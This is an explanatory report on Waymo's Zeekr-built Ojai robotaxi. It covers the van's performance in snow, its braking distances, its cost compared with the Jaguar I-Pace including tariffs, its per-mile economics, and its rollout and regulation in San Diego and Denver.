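The equipment may vary from vehicle to vehicle. Waymo said in 2024 that it could adjust sensor cleaning for colder climates. A vehicle it displayed in Denver in September 2025 had no sensor wipers, though The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that newer versions heading to the city would have them. The Ojai has fewer cameras to keep clean than the Jaguar. Waymo's accounts don't cover how quickly the heaters melt ice or how heavy a snowfall the wipers can keep up with.

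### Snowflakes in the lidar data

Falling snow interferes with even a clean lidar. When a laser pulse hits a snowflake, some of the light reflects back, and the lidar records a point where there is no obstacle. Park and Shim (2026) write in *LIORNet* that such false points can "dominate the point cloud". If the software treats them as obstacles, the car may brake unnecessarily, but filtering out too many points may also remove part of a pedestrian.

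Park and Shim group the existing filters into three kinds and find faults in each:

- Distance-based filters look at how far apart the points are. Flakes tend to produce isolated points, but so does a real object far from the car.
- Intensity-based filters look at the strength of the echo, which is usually weaker from a flake than from a solid surface. Many use a fixed cutoff that doesn't adapt when the weather changes.
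- Learning-based filters train a neural network on examples. People have to label the flakes in those examples, which is expensive, and the network may work poorly in unfamiliar conditions or take too much computing power.

Their own method combines all three principles and creates its training labels automatically. Researchers were still proposing new filters in March 2026, so published work had not solved the problem, though Waymo's private methods may be more advanced.

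Waymo reworked both the lidar and the radar for bad weather. The radar should help most in snow, because falling snow affects it less than lidar. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Hawkins that cameras will have "a lot of trouble with blowing snow" and that a system with several types of sensor should cope better. Waymo has shown what its cameras see in snow, but those images don't show how often the system misses a person or how far away it first detects one.

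Such numbers would need careful interpretation anyway, because the effect of weather on lidar detection is hard to separate from other differences between scenes, which is the subject of *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026). For example, a snowy street may have fewer pedestrians and more widely spaced traffic than the same street in summer, so a simple comparison of detection scores could make snow look more or less harmful than it is.

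### Roads that change shape

Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana considers falling snow a smaller problem than its effect on the roads, which "completely change when there's snow" (quoted in Westword, 2025).

Snow hides lane markings first, and Zhu says autonomous vehicles must then rely on maps and on the vehicles around them. Waymo's detailed maps should be an advantage. But after a storm, drivers often follow tire tracks that don't match the painted lanes, and a plow may leave a bank of snow where the map shows a place to park. A van that kept strictly to its map could drive or stop where other vehicles don't. Waymo says its system also takes cues from other road users and adapts to blocked roads.

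Koopman said people can recognize a stop sign when only a third of it is visible, but machine learning can struggle to do so if its training didn't include partly hidden signs. Zhu said inconsistent plowing is also hard for AI, which has trouble picking up subtle cues such as curb edges and snowbanks.

Waymo told PhillyVoice in early 2026 that its cars could identify snowbanks and drive around them, but that it was still working on where to drop off passengers. A rider who arrives beside a snowbank can tap a "pull ahead" button or ask Rider Support to move the car. In March, Karp listed charging in freezing temperatures and coordinating with road maintenance and closures as unfinished work. These problems are mostly inconveniences, but they affect whether people can depend on the service in winter.

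### Grip and braking distance

Snow also makes it harder to stop. To bring a vehicle to rest, friction between the tires and the road has to remove its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is the vehicle's mass and v its speed. On a level road the greatest available friction force is μmg. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared, and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. Over a braking distance d, that force removes energy equal to μmgd. Setting the two amounts equal gives:

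d = v² / (2μg)

The mass cancels out, so a full van and an empty one have the same braking distance in this simplified model. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, and halving the grip doubles it. Waymo has given no friction values in its accounts of winter driving, so the values of μ below are rough assumptions. The distances leave out reaction time.

| Surface | Assumed μ | Braking distance from 30 mph | Braking distance from 65 mph |
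|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 13 m | 61 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 46 m | 215 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 92 m | 430 m |

At 30 mph, the van needs 33 more meters to stop on packed snow than on a dry road, which is more than the width of many city intersections. A computer's quick reactions can't make up for that extra distance, but if the van slowed to 16 mph, it could stop on packed snow in 13 meters, the same distance it needs from 30 mph on a dry road.

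Stopping from 65 mph on ice would take more than 300 meters, the range Waymo gave for the I-Pace's lidar. Longer sensor range is therefore more useful on an icy freeway than on a dry one, but falling snow can reduce that range. Driving much more slowly is again safer.

InsideEVs points out that electric vehicles manage traction well because they can adjust power to the wheels in a fraction of a second. This helps a van pull away without spinning its wheels, but it doesn't add grip for braking. Tires can add that grip, and Waymo doesn't say in its winter post which ones the Ojai uses.

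To slow down in time, the van has to estimate how slippery the road is. Waymo says its AI can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface using what the vehicle "sees (and feels)". When the system detects lower traction, it changes the van's speed, acceleration and braking. Each vehicle also works as a "mobile weather station". Chen told Hawkins that if one hits a slippery patch, it sends the location to the rest of the fleet.

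Black ice is the hardest case. Zhu calls it "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors", while Chen says Waymo's existing system can handle it and cites freezing weather in Austin. Both can be true if the car slows down when the temperature makes ice likely, or responds when its wheels begin to slip. Sharing the ice's location with other vehicles in the fleet protects those that follow, but not the one that finds the ice. Sharing also works best with many Waymo vehicles on the road, and the company had only a few dozen vans in Denver in August 2026 (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*).

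### Winter testing before Denver opened

Waymo began winter testing with vehicles that preceded the Ojai. Fortune (2017) reported that the company was about to start testing on public roads in Michigan, with a backup driver in the driver's seat. TechCrunch reported that Waymo also tested in Buffalo, New York, in the winter of 2023–24.

For the next winter's tests, Waymo chose Truckee in California's Sierra Nevada, Upstate New York, and Michigan from the Upper Peninsula to the Detroit area. TechCrunch reported that Waymo would test both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Jalopnik's *Chasing Winter Storms Will Be A Frigid Nightmare For Waymo* notes that lake-effect storms, which pick up moisture from the Great Lakes, can drop more than an inch of snow an hour and reduce visibility to almost nothing.

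By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions. That is useful for finding faults and training the software, but very little for measuring safety. Even 90,000 miles would be less than 0.1 percent of the 100 million driverless miles Waymo cited in the same post. Chen acknowledged that snow often makes up less than 5 percent of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent.

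Waymo tries to fill the gap with simulation and with tests on closed courses, where its cars can lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. One simulated scene puts snow on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, which had a once-in-a-century snowfall in early 2025. Simulation can repeat a rare storm thousands of times, but the results depend on how accurately it models snowflakes, slush and tire grip.

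Chen expected the winter of 2025–26 to be "a really important season". Waymo brought both Jaguars and Zeekr vans to Denver that fall (Waymo, 2025). In December, Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) reported that the cars were still mapping streets and would next be tested in autonomous mode with a driver on board. But little snow fell that winter. Colorado Climate Center's *Water Year 2026 In Review* records the state's warmest winter in 131 years of data and its lowest snowpack.

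The Denver tests also had humans in the driver's seat throughout those months, according to Fish's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in July that driverless rides for employees were just beginning. Waymo therefore did little testing in snow in Denver that winter, and none of it was driverless.

Waymo told Fish that its vehicles had gained enough winter experience elsewhere, including lake-effect snow in the Midwest, freezing rain in the Northeast and "routine snowstorms in Minneapolis", and that the whole fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns. This is fair, because snow-covered lanes in Minneapolis pose much the same problem as those in Denver. Waymo (2025) had started in Minneapolis in November with a mix of Jaguars and Zeekr vans. But MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025) reported that those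 cars, too, had a driver behind the wheel at the time, and PhillyVoice reported that Waymo had not yet deployed fully driverless cars in Philadelphia.

On 3 March 2026, Waymo released videos of its vehicles on snowy roads in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington. The videos show that the system can drive in snow at least some of the time. A count of how often the person at the wheel had to take over would be more informative, but none appears to have been published for these drives.

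### Denver's first snow with driverless vans

Denver has much harsher winters than any city Waymo had opened in before. The Next Web puts the city's average snowfall at about 56 inches a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in the service. The 30-year average at Denver's airport is lower, at 47 inches.

Denver's first accumulating snow usually comes around 19 October. In 2026, there was still none on 2 December, according to Lockley's *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains* (2026). The Denver Focal's *Denver Nears Record for Latest First Measurable Snow as Winter Stays Away* (2026) called it the second-longest wait on record. The vans' first three months of public service in the city therefore provide almost no evidence of how they handle snow.

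That changed in the first weekend of December. Rhodes (2026), in *Snowstorm Weather Forecast In Colorado*, reported a forecast of 5 to 8 inches of snow in Denver by the end of the weekend. On Sunday, 6 December, Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) reported 8 to 12 inches in parts of Colorado and snow-covered roads in the Denver area and along Interstate 25 (*科羅拉多州冬季風暴 部分地區積雪8至12吋*, 2026).

No report from that day appears to say whether Waymo ran, slowed or paused its Denver service, or whether any vans got stuck or crashed. A pause would not contradict the claim Waymo made in May, since serving a snowy city doesn't require driving through every storm. The claim would be more doubtful if the vans stayed parked for days afterward while human taxi drivers were back at work on the same packed snow.

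## How much cheaper is the Ojai than the I-Pace?

Waymo says the Ojai's self-driving system costs less than the I-Pace's, but it does not appear to have published a price for either system or either vehicle. In the most quoted outside estimate, the investment bank Morgan Stanley puts a finished Ojai at about $125,000 and a finished I-Pace at about $200,000, a difference of about $75,000. That estimate seems to leave out the US tariff on Chinese electric cars, which at least doubles the price of the van before Waymo starts work on it. With the tariff included, the saving could be as small as $9,000, depending on what the self-driving equipment costs.

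### What Waymo has said

In August 2024, Waymo wrote that it had "significantly reduced the cost" of its sixth-generation system, and in February 2026 it described a "streamlined configuration that drives down costs". Both statements are about the self-driving system, not the whole vehicle. Highways News' *Latest Waymo robotaxi to have fewer sensors to save costs* pointed out that the 2024 claim did not account for wider economic conditions, and that new tariffs on Chinese electric cars might undo some of the saving.

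Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli, quoted in Molla's *What Waymo’s new van means for Tesla*, called the smaller number of sensors "one big part" of making the vehicle cheaper to produce in quantity.

New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reports that Waymo says the new system costs under $20,000 per vehicle, less than half as much as the old one. Electrek gives the same figure, but only as what the system "is expected to cost". No Waymo announcement seems to contain the figure, so it is safer to treat it as an outside estimate.

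### The price of the van

The base vehicle probably costs about $38,000. Carscoops, citing a Forbes investigation, reports that US import declarations list its value at about that amount, close to a $39,000 sticker price in China. But Newmobility.news, describing the same investigation, calls the $39,000 price hypothetical. Molla's $38,000 is the retail price of "a similar build", so it doesn't show what Waymo pays. A company buying thousands of vans without self-driving or communications equipment might well get them for less.

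The tariff rate is less certain, because news outlets cite the same Forbes report for different figures. Carscoops and Newmobility.news give 127.5 percent, while the car-industry news service AutoTechInsight gives 102.5 percent.

The two rates differ by 25 percentage points, and a single duty probably explains this:

- The US tariff schedule sets an ordinary duty of 2.5 percent on passenger cars.
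- In 2024, the Biden administration raised the additional tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25 to 100 percent. Together with the ordinary duty, that makes 102.5 percent.
- In spring 2025, President Trump imposed a further 25 percent on imported cars, including minivans, on top of existing duties. That makes 127.5 percent.

The higher rate is therefore more likely for vans that arrived in 2026, and the lower one looks like the 2024 rate carried forward. However, none of these reports lists the separate duties. The US government has changed its tariffs several times since 2025, so Waymo may have paid different rates on different shipments.

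The Next Web writes that Waymo imports "stripped-down bodies" and so pays duty on only $10,000 to $20,000 per van. At 127.5 percent, the duty would then be about $13,000 to $26,000 instead of $48,000.

This claim conflicts with the import declarations that Carscoops describes and with The Next Web's own figure of $38,000 for the base vehicle. Customs duty normally applies to the price the importer pays. Importing the van without self-driving equipment excludes the value of that equipment, but it doesn't reduce the price of the van itself. The car tariff also applies to an unfinished van if it already has the essential character of a complete one under US customs rules, and a van with a battery, motor, seats and doors almost certainly does.

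CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* cites a report that the shipping records don't list Waymo as the recipient. But Zeekr has no other known American customer for this vehicle. If the declared value is right, the duty on the 3,200 vans counted by August 2026 is $125 million to $155 million.

### Building up the cost of an Ojai

Estimates of the self-driving equipment cluster around $20,000 and $25,000. The lower one appears in Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* as well as in Electrek, and Carscoops and CleanTechnica use the higher one. Adding them to the price of the van gives these totals:

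| | Tariff of 102.5% | Tariff of 127.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Tariff | $38,950 | $48,450 |
| Van on arrival | $76,950 | $86,450 |
| With equipment at $20,000 | $96,950 | $106,450 |
| With equipment at $25,000 | $101,950 | $111,450 |
| Left over to reach $125,000 | $23,050 to $28,050 | $13,550 to $18,550 |

On these numbers, the tariff is the largest single cost in the vehicle, about twice the cost of the self-driving equipment. This contradicts Electrek's statement that the van becomes expensive only once Waymo adds its sensors and computer.

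An equipment cost of $20,000 is plausible for the parts alone. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, puts a lidar at around $1,000 and the computer at $10,000 to $14,000. Four lidars and a computer would cost $14,000 to $18,000, leaving $2,000 to $6,000 for 13 cameras and six radars, an average of roughly $100 to $300 each. That is low for a new 17-megapixel camera, but not absurd for parts bought in bulk.

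CleanTechnica notes that its $25,000 for parts excludes installation. Workers in Mesa, Arizona, have to mount and check the equipment, and the vans have to be shipped there from across the Pacific. Gary Black Tracker (2026), which follows the investor of that name, allows $10,000 for integration and shipping. This would bring the cost of the Ojai to between $107,000 and $121,000. Spare parts, rejected vehicles and a share of the factory's costs could account for the rest of the $125,000.

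In Molla's breakdown of Morgan Stanley's estimate, a $38,000 van plus $85,000 of self-driving upgrades makes $123,000, with no line for the tariff. The build-up in the table also ends near $125,000, but it doesn't confirm the bank's estimate because it includes a large tariff and equipment costing about a quarter as much. If the bank's $85,000 covers only equipment and labor, adding the tariff would raise the Ojai's cost to between $162,000 and $171,000. If the $85,000 already includes the tariff, the equipment would cost around $40,000.

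### The I-Pace's missing $85,000

Morgan Stanley's figures for the I-Pace do add up. A $75,000 car and $120,000 to $130,000 of equipment come to between $195,000 and $205,000.

These figures conflict with the lower equipment estimates. If the sixth-generation system costs just under $20,000, and this is a little less than half the cost of the fifth, the fifth-generation system cost about $40,000. Adding the $75,000 car brings the total to about $115,000, which is $85,000 less than the usual $200,000 figure. The Next Web prints the $200,000 total, the $75,000 car price and the claimed halving of equipment costs in the same paragraph without noting that they conflict.

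The estimates most likely differ because they count different things. A $40,000 figure may cover only parts, while a figure of $120,000 or more may also include labor, testing and a share of development costs. The age of the estimates could also matter, since lidar was much more expensive when Waymo designed the Jaguar's system around 2020.

The $75,000 for the car is also doubtful, because it is close to the retail price and Waymo, a very large customer, may have received a discount. A discount would reduce the saving from replacing the I-Pace. A column on longform.social gives a range of $120,000 to $200,000 for the finished car, and the low end is close to the $115,000 calculated above.

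### Four versions of the saving

A fair comparison must count equipment the same way for both vehicles. The table leaves out the duty on the Austrian-built I-Pace. At the ordinary 2.5 percent rate, the duty would add less than $2,000.

| How the figures are combined | I-Pace | Ojai | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's totals | $200,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 |
| Morgan Stanley's equipment costs, tariff added | $200,000 | $162,000–171,000 | $29,000–38,000 |
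| Lower equipment costs for both, tariff added | $115,000 | $97,000–106,000 | $9,000–18,000 |
| High equipment cost for the I-Pace, low for the Ojai, tariff added | $200,000 | $97,000–106,000 | $94,000–103,000 |

The last row is the least reliable because it combines a broad estimate for one vehicle with what may be only the cost of parts for the other, yet the most optimistic claims are based on it. Electrek expects the finished Ojai to cost less than half as much as the I-Pace. This fits the figures at a tariff of 102.5 percent, but not quite at the 127.5 percent that the same article reports.

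Other estimates give a saving of $75,000 from different prices. CBT News puts the Ojai at around $75,000, which it calls half the price of the Jaguar. The blog Live in the Future spreads $175,000 for the Jaguar and $100,000 for the Ojai over four years. Their agreement is only limited support for the figure, because CBT News says its estimate rests partly on "educated guesses", and Black's itemized $75,000 for the Ojai doesn't include a tariff either.

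The evidence suggests that the Ojai is cheaper, probably by tens of thousands of dollars. The tariff reduces Waymo's saving by $39,000 to $48,000. The Hyundai Ioniq 5 avoids the tariff because Hyundai builds it in Georgia, and Molla gives its price as $35,000. With $20,000 of equipment it would cost $55,000, at least $40,000 less than the total for an Ojai calculated the same way.

### From dollars per vehicle to cents per mile

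A taxi company cares more about the cost per mile than the price of the car. A saving of $75,000 on a car that lasts 300,000 miles works out to 25 cents a mile.

Nobody knows yet how long an Ojai will last. Live in the Future assumes a four-year life, following a Bank of America analysis, and 120 miles of driving a day, which comes to about 175,000 miles. At that rate, 300,000 miles would take nearly seven years and 500,000 miles more than eleven.

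| Saving per vehicle | Over 175,000 miles | Over 300,000 miles | Over 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | 43 cents | 25 cents | 15 cents |
| $38,000 | 22 cents | 13 cents | 8 cents |
| $9,000 | 5 cents | 3 cents | 2 cents |

The table assumes that both vehicles last equally long. The saving can disappear if the Ojai wears out sooner. At $200,000 over 300,000 miles, an I-Pace costs 67 cents a mile, and a $125,000 Ojai would cost the same per mile if it lasted 187,500 miles. The I-Pace could also wear out first, as the longform.social column calls it notorious for unreliable batteries. Neither vehicle is likely to have much resale value, although the column reports that used Waymo batteries will be reused as grid storage in California and Texas.

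A cheaper vehicle also means less borrowing. In October 2026, Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Bloomberg reported that the interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (cited in Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). On $75,000 of borrowing, that margin alone costs about $3,900 a year, or 9 cents a mile at 120 miles a day. The amount would shrink if Waymo paid the loan down.

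Robotaxis earn nothing on the miles they drive empty to their next passenger or back to the depot. If a third of all miles were empty, a saving of 25 cents a mile would come to 37.5 cents for each mile with a passenger.

### Costs that stay the same

In December 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that Waymo's service cost $1.43 a mile to run, according to the investment platform Webull. The bank expected the vehicles planned for 2026 to lower this to between $0.99 and $1.08, partly because their base vehicles are cheaper than the Jaguar. That would save 35 to 44 cents a mile, or roughly a quarter to a third. A $75,000 saving spread over 300,000 miles is 25 cents a mile, which would explain more than half of the reduction.

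About a dollar a mile in costs would remain, and much of it depends little on which car Waymo buys. Live in the Future assumes that insurance costs $8,000 a year for either vehicle, or 18 cents a mile at 120 miles a day. Morgan Stanley thinks insurance could become cheaper if robotaxis keep improving their safety record, but that depends on how well the Waymo Driver drives. Electricity would cost about 8 cents a mile for either car, assuming each uses a third of a kilowatt-hour per mile at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour.

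Waymo also has to pay for depots and for remote staff who help vehicles and passengers. Stumpf notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that expansion takes more of these workers as well as more vans. The cost of remote staff per mile falls only if the cars need help less often or each worker can look after more of them. Better software could achieve this in either the Jaguar or the Ojai.

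The Ojai may save some money on daily upkeep. Waymo claims that the van charges faster, is easier to clean, and is easier to repair because of its modular design, according to ai-news-9hr.pages.dev's *Here Comes Ojai, Waymo’s New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* (2026).

Easier cleaning probably saves only a little. Suppose a car needs 20 minutes of cleaning a day by someone who costs $30 an hour. That is $10 a day, or 8 cents a mile, so halving the time would save 4 cents a mile. Doors or sensors that workers can replace in an hour instead of a day might save more, because the car would be back on the road sooner.

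### Can the Ojai make the service profitable?

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division whose revenue comes mainly from autonomous rides and internet services. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Revenue had grown 8 percent in a year, while the loss had grown 43 percent, from $1.43 billion.

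These results barely reflect the Ojai's economics, because in early August, halfway through the quarter, Waymo had only a little over 300 of the vans carrying passengers. Companies also spread a vehicle's price over the years they expect to use it, so a cheaper van lowers the reported loss gradually.

The argument that the Ojai can make Waymo profitable depends on growth. Writing and testing the software costs roughly the same for 4,000 vehicles as for 20,000, so each additional vehicle helps pay for that work as long as its fares exceed its own running costs. Cutting those running costs from $1.43 to about $1 a mile leaves more of each fare to pay for the software and lets Waymo charge less where it has competition. The equipment could also get cheaper with volume. A hypothetical $200 million cost of setting up production would be $50,000 per vehicle for 4,000 vehicles, but $10,000 for 20,000.

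Waymo seems to be planning for growth on this scale. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the company wants to go from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Buying 16,000 more vehicles would cost $2 billion at Morgan Stanley's price for the Ojai and $3.2 billion at its price for the I-Pace. Either sum would fit within the $5 billion loan, but the cheaper van would leave $1.2 billion more for depots and staff. Waymo first sought a little over $3 billion, as Dina notes, and lenders were willing to provide more, but the margin of 5.25 points suggests that they see real risk in the plan.

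The argument against the Ojai's lower price making a large difference is that vehicles account for too little of the loss. If all 4,000 of Waymo's vehicles were Ojais and each saved $75,000 over four years, the company would save $75 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of the loss at Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, which is losing money at a rate of $8.2 billion a year. With 20,000 Ojais, the saving would be $375 million a year, still under 5 percent. The division's loss includes other businesses, but the saving would be large relative to Waymo's own loss only if Waymo accounted for a small part of the total.

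Most of the money would have to come from fares instead. Even if Waymo earned 50 cents a mile above its running costs, 20,000 vehicles driving 120 miles a day would make about $440 million a year after those costs. That might be enough for a company that had finished developing its technology, but Waymo is still preparing launches in new cities and countries, as well as another vehicle.

Competition could also force Waymo to pass the saving on to passengers. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Tesla robotaxi costs about $36,000 and expects the Cybercab to cost $25,000. It estimated Tesla's running costs at 81 cents a mile, below even its forecast for Waymo's new vehicles. Tesla still has to show that it can run a large service without safety monitors. If it does, Waymo may have to lower its fares, and the van's lower running costs would then do more to maintain its margins than to raise them.

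The Ojai alone is therefore unlikely to make Waymo profitable. But it makes each new vehicle cheaper, which Waymo needs because its service must grow several times over to cover its development costs. Alphabet's 2027 results should be the first to include thousands of Ojais for a full year, though outsiders will have trouble seeing the effect as long as Alphabet reports Waymo's costs within its Other Bets segment.

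## Where can the public ride in an Ojai?

The public can ride in an Ojai in at least six cities. In San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Diego, anyone with the Waymo app can order a trip. In Denver and Las Vegas, Waymo has been gradually admitting people who signed up, and it doesn't appear to have opened the service to everyone in either city by 6 December 2026.

Tampa may be a seventh city. Waymo took its first public riders there on 1 September, the same day as in Denver and San Diego. In Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), marketing chief Suzanne Philion says all three launches bring "our newest vehicle platform" to more riders. But Electrek names only Denver and San Diego as cities where riders get the Zeekr-built Ojai.

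### From free rides to a general opening

On 28 May 2026, Waymo announced free Ojai rides for selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, whose feedback it wanted on the new vehicle. The first public passengers rode in June. Waymo planned to admit more riders over the following months, to add cities such as San Diego, Denver and Las Vegas, and to open its doors "even wider to everyone" later in the year.

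On 19 August, Waymo made the van available to all its riders in the first three cities, Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* put the number of vans in service at about 300, so a passenger in those cities was still much more likely to get a Jaguar. A week later, Garcia (2026) wrote in *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles* that the vans were running alongside the existing I-Paces.

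### California's two permissions

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive on public roads without a human driver, and in which areas and conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires one level of permission for free rides and a higher one for paid rides, and it reviews the company's passenger safety plan.

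Over the summer, both the I-Pace and the Ojai could pick up passengers in San Francisco, but Waymo could charge only for rides in the I-Pace. The DMV had approved the Ojai, and Waymo was still waiting for the CPUC to decide whether it could charge for trips in the van. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California* (2026) reported on 10 July that the delay was also keeping Waymo out of parts of Northern and Southern California. Ojai rides could remain free until the end of September or later.

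Waymo presented the free rides it announced in May as a way to gather feedback. That was probably true, but in California the rides had to be free. The CPUC has no authority in Arizona, so Waymo chose to make them free in Phoenix.

The CPUC decided in mid-August to let Waymo expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported on 15 August in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. The approval almost certainly allowed Waymo to charge for the Ojai as well, because the van's fares had been waiting for the same decision. Consistent with this, Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles four days after that report.

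Uber and Lyft drivers had also demonstrated outside the CPUC's San Francisco headquarters in January 2026, asking the state to take driverless taxis off the streets, according to the Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). The drivers cited safety, though they compete with Waymo for passengers.

### San Diego

San Diego shows how the two permissions work. On 8 July, Waymo said it would soon begin driving there with no one behind the wheel and only its employees as passengers. It could prepare for this while the CPUC was still considering its application, because the DMV decides whether a car may drive itself, while a company needs the CPUC's permission to carry the public. Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that the company had "the final approval" to start service by 21 August.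 The first public rides, in Ojais, began eleven days later.

Taxi drivers, unions and some city officials had opposed Waymo's arrival, but they had little power to prevent it. In California, two state agencies, the DMV and the CPUC, decide whether to grant these permits. Cities don't issue their own, though a city council can lobby the CPUC, as anyone else can.

In its launch announcement, Waymo responded to such concerns in general terms, without addressing the effect on taxi drivers' incomes. The company said it had worked with local first responders, kept officials informed and talked to community groups. It also cited its own count of 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers.

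Waymo also quoted local supporters. Julia Cardenas, who heads the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, welcomed the service because there would be no driver to turn away her dog. Bob Kelly of the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation welcomed it for older people. These benefits are real, but the people who receive them are not the ones who may lose work.

On 14 October, six weeks after the first rides, Waymo let anyone in San Diego order a ride. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced this opening along with those in San Antonio and Tampa, and said the three cities combined had already had "hundreds of thousands of riders". The announcement included San Antonio's airport but not San Diego's.

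Waymo's launch post doesn't give the size of the San Diego service area. On 27 October, Waymo said it was extending the area north to La Jolla, a coastal district about a dozen miles from downtown. This was one of five expansions that together added nearly 250 square miles, mostly in places that already had Jaguars. Waymo didn't say how much of the added area was in San Diego.

### Denver

Waymo admitted its first public riders in Denver on the same day as in San Diego, also in Ojais, but it has progressed more slowly in Denver since then. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) told readers not to count on getting a ride that day. Tens of thousands of people had joined the waitlist, and Waymo was inviting them on a rolling basis without saying how many would get in at first. Electrek's statement that "anyone can hail a ride" after the launch was wrong for Denver, and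 its own article says that Waymo would let people in gradually.

Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Diego and Tampa in October, but not in Denver, the third city in the September launch. It had announced no general opening there on its blog by 28 October, and none seems to have followed. Denver's service has now been limited to invited riders for 14 weeks, compared with six in San Diego. That isn't unusually long, since Dallas and Houston both admitted their first riders in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August, while Nashville took from April to late June.

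Waymo hasn't explained the difference, but winter and the number of vans are possible reasons. The Colorado Sun's *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon." Here's what you should know* (2026) puts Waymo's national service at up to half a million rides a week with about 3,500 cars, or roughly 20 rides per car per day. At that rate, 50 vans could provide about 1,000 rides a day, enough for 30,000 people to take one trip each per month. An invitation list keeps demand close to what a small fleet can handle, so invited riders don't face very long waits.

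Riders can shorten the wait for an invitation by subscribing to Waymo Premier, which Waymo introduced in June. It costs $29.99 a month and includes early access in new cities and priority for pickups.

#### Service area and fares

The Denver service covers 60 square miles. It extends from the junction of Interstate 25 and U.S. 36 in the north to the University of Denver in the south, and from parts of Sheridan Boulevard in the west to near Central Park in the east. It includes downtown, Capitol Hill, Cherry Creek and the main stadiums. Denver covers about 155 square miles, a third of which is the airport, so Prentzel's description of the service area as most of the city is fair only if the airport is excluded.

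Earlier reports give other figures. Waymo's spokesman Chris Bonelli told The Colorado Sun in August to expect about 50 square miles, the usual size of a first service area, and said that the Phoenix area had since grown to 350. Westword's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* reported this as a "50-mile radius" within the city limits, which is impossible because a circle of that radius would cover about 7,850 square miles, some fifty times the area of Denver.

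At launch, the vans did not use freeways or serve Denver International Airport. Waymo told Westword that it planned to add both within months, but it suspended freeway rides in November, which makes that less likely. To serve the airport, Waymo needs a permit and must register as a commercial operator, as Uber and Lyft do. Waymo and the airport were still in talks in September and had not set a date.

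Bonelli said Denver fares would be "comparable to other ride-hailing options", varying with demand and the time of day. The price-comparison service RideWise found that the average Waymo ride nationally in 2026 cost $19.69, 13 percent more than Uber and 27 percent more than Lyft. Waymo doesn't accept tips, so an Uber ride with a 13 percent tip or a Lyft ride with a 27 percent tip would cost about the same. These averages come mostly from Jaguar rides in other cities, so they are only a rough guide to Denver fares.

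#### Who is in charge in Colorado

Colorado has no equivalent of California's DMV review. A 2017 law lets driverless cars operate anywhere in the state as long as they obey state and federal road rules. Bonelli said Waymo itself chose the limits of the Denver service.

During the early mapping drives, GovTech's *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency* reported that no state agency independently oversaw driverless vehicles. In March, Hoodline (2026) wrote that the Colorado Public Utilities Commission had signaled it would license Waymo and require insurance. These reports don't necessarily conflict, because a commission can check that a taxi company is insured and registered without testing whether its software drives safely.

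The rules for traffic violations are also incomplete. Sherri Mendez, a spokesperson for the Colorado State Patrol, told The Colorado Sun that officers can pull over a driverless car but can't issue a citation, because state law doesn't count the operating company as a driver. Denver's police handle moving violations within the city, and a city spokesman could find no citations issued to Waymo. If officers have nobody to cite, the lack of citations is weak evidence that the vans obey traffic laws. Waymo's vans can still get parking tickets.

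#### Objections and state politics

Colorado taxi companies have challenged part of Waymo's state permitting, but this didn't stop the launch. The companies argue that driverless cars compete unfairly and raise safety concerns, according to Axios.

The drivers' union, Colorado Independent Drivers United, calls Waymo a "direct threat to drivers' jobs". It was already campaigning against the company in October 2025, when one of its organizers, Steve Lustig, told Westword that driving is only part of the work and that a robot can't recommend a restaurant.

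When Westword's reporter tried the Ojai's Gemini assistant in August, it suggested nearby coffee shops but failed to play music on request. She found the suggestions less meaningful than recommendations from someone who had tried the coffee. She also pointed out that a passenger who needs help getting in or loading bags has nobody to ask.

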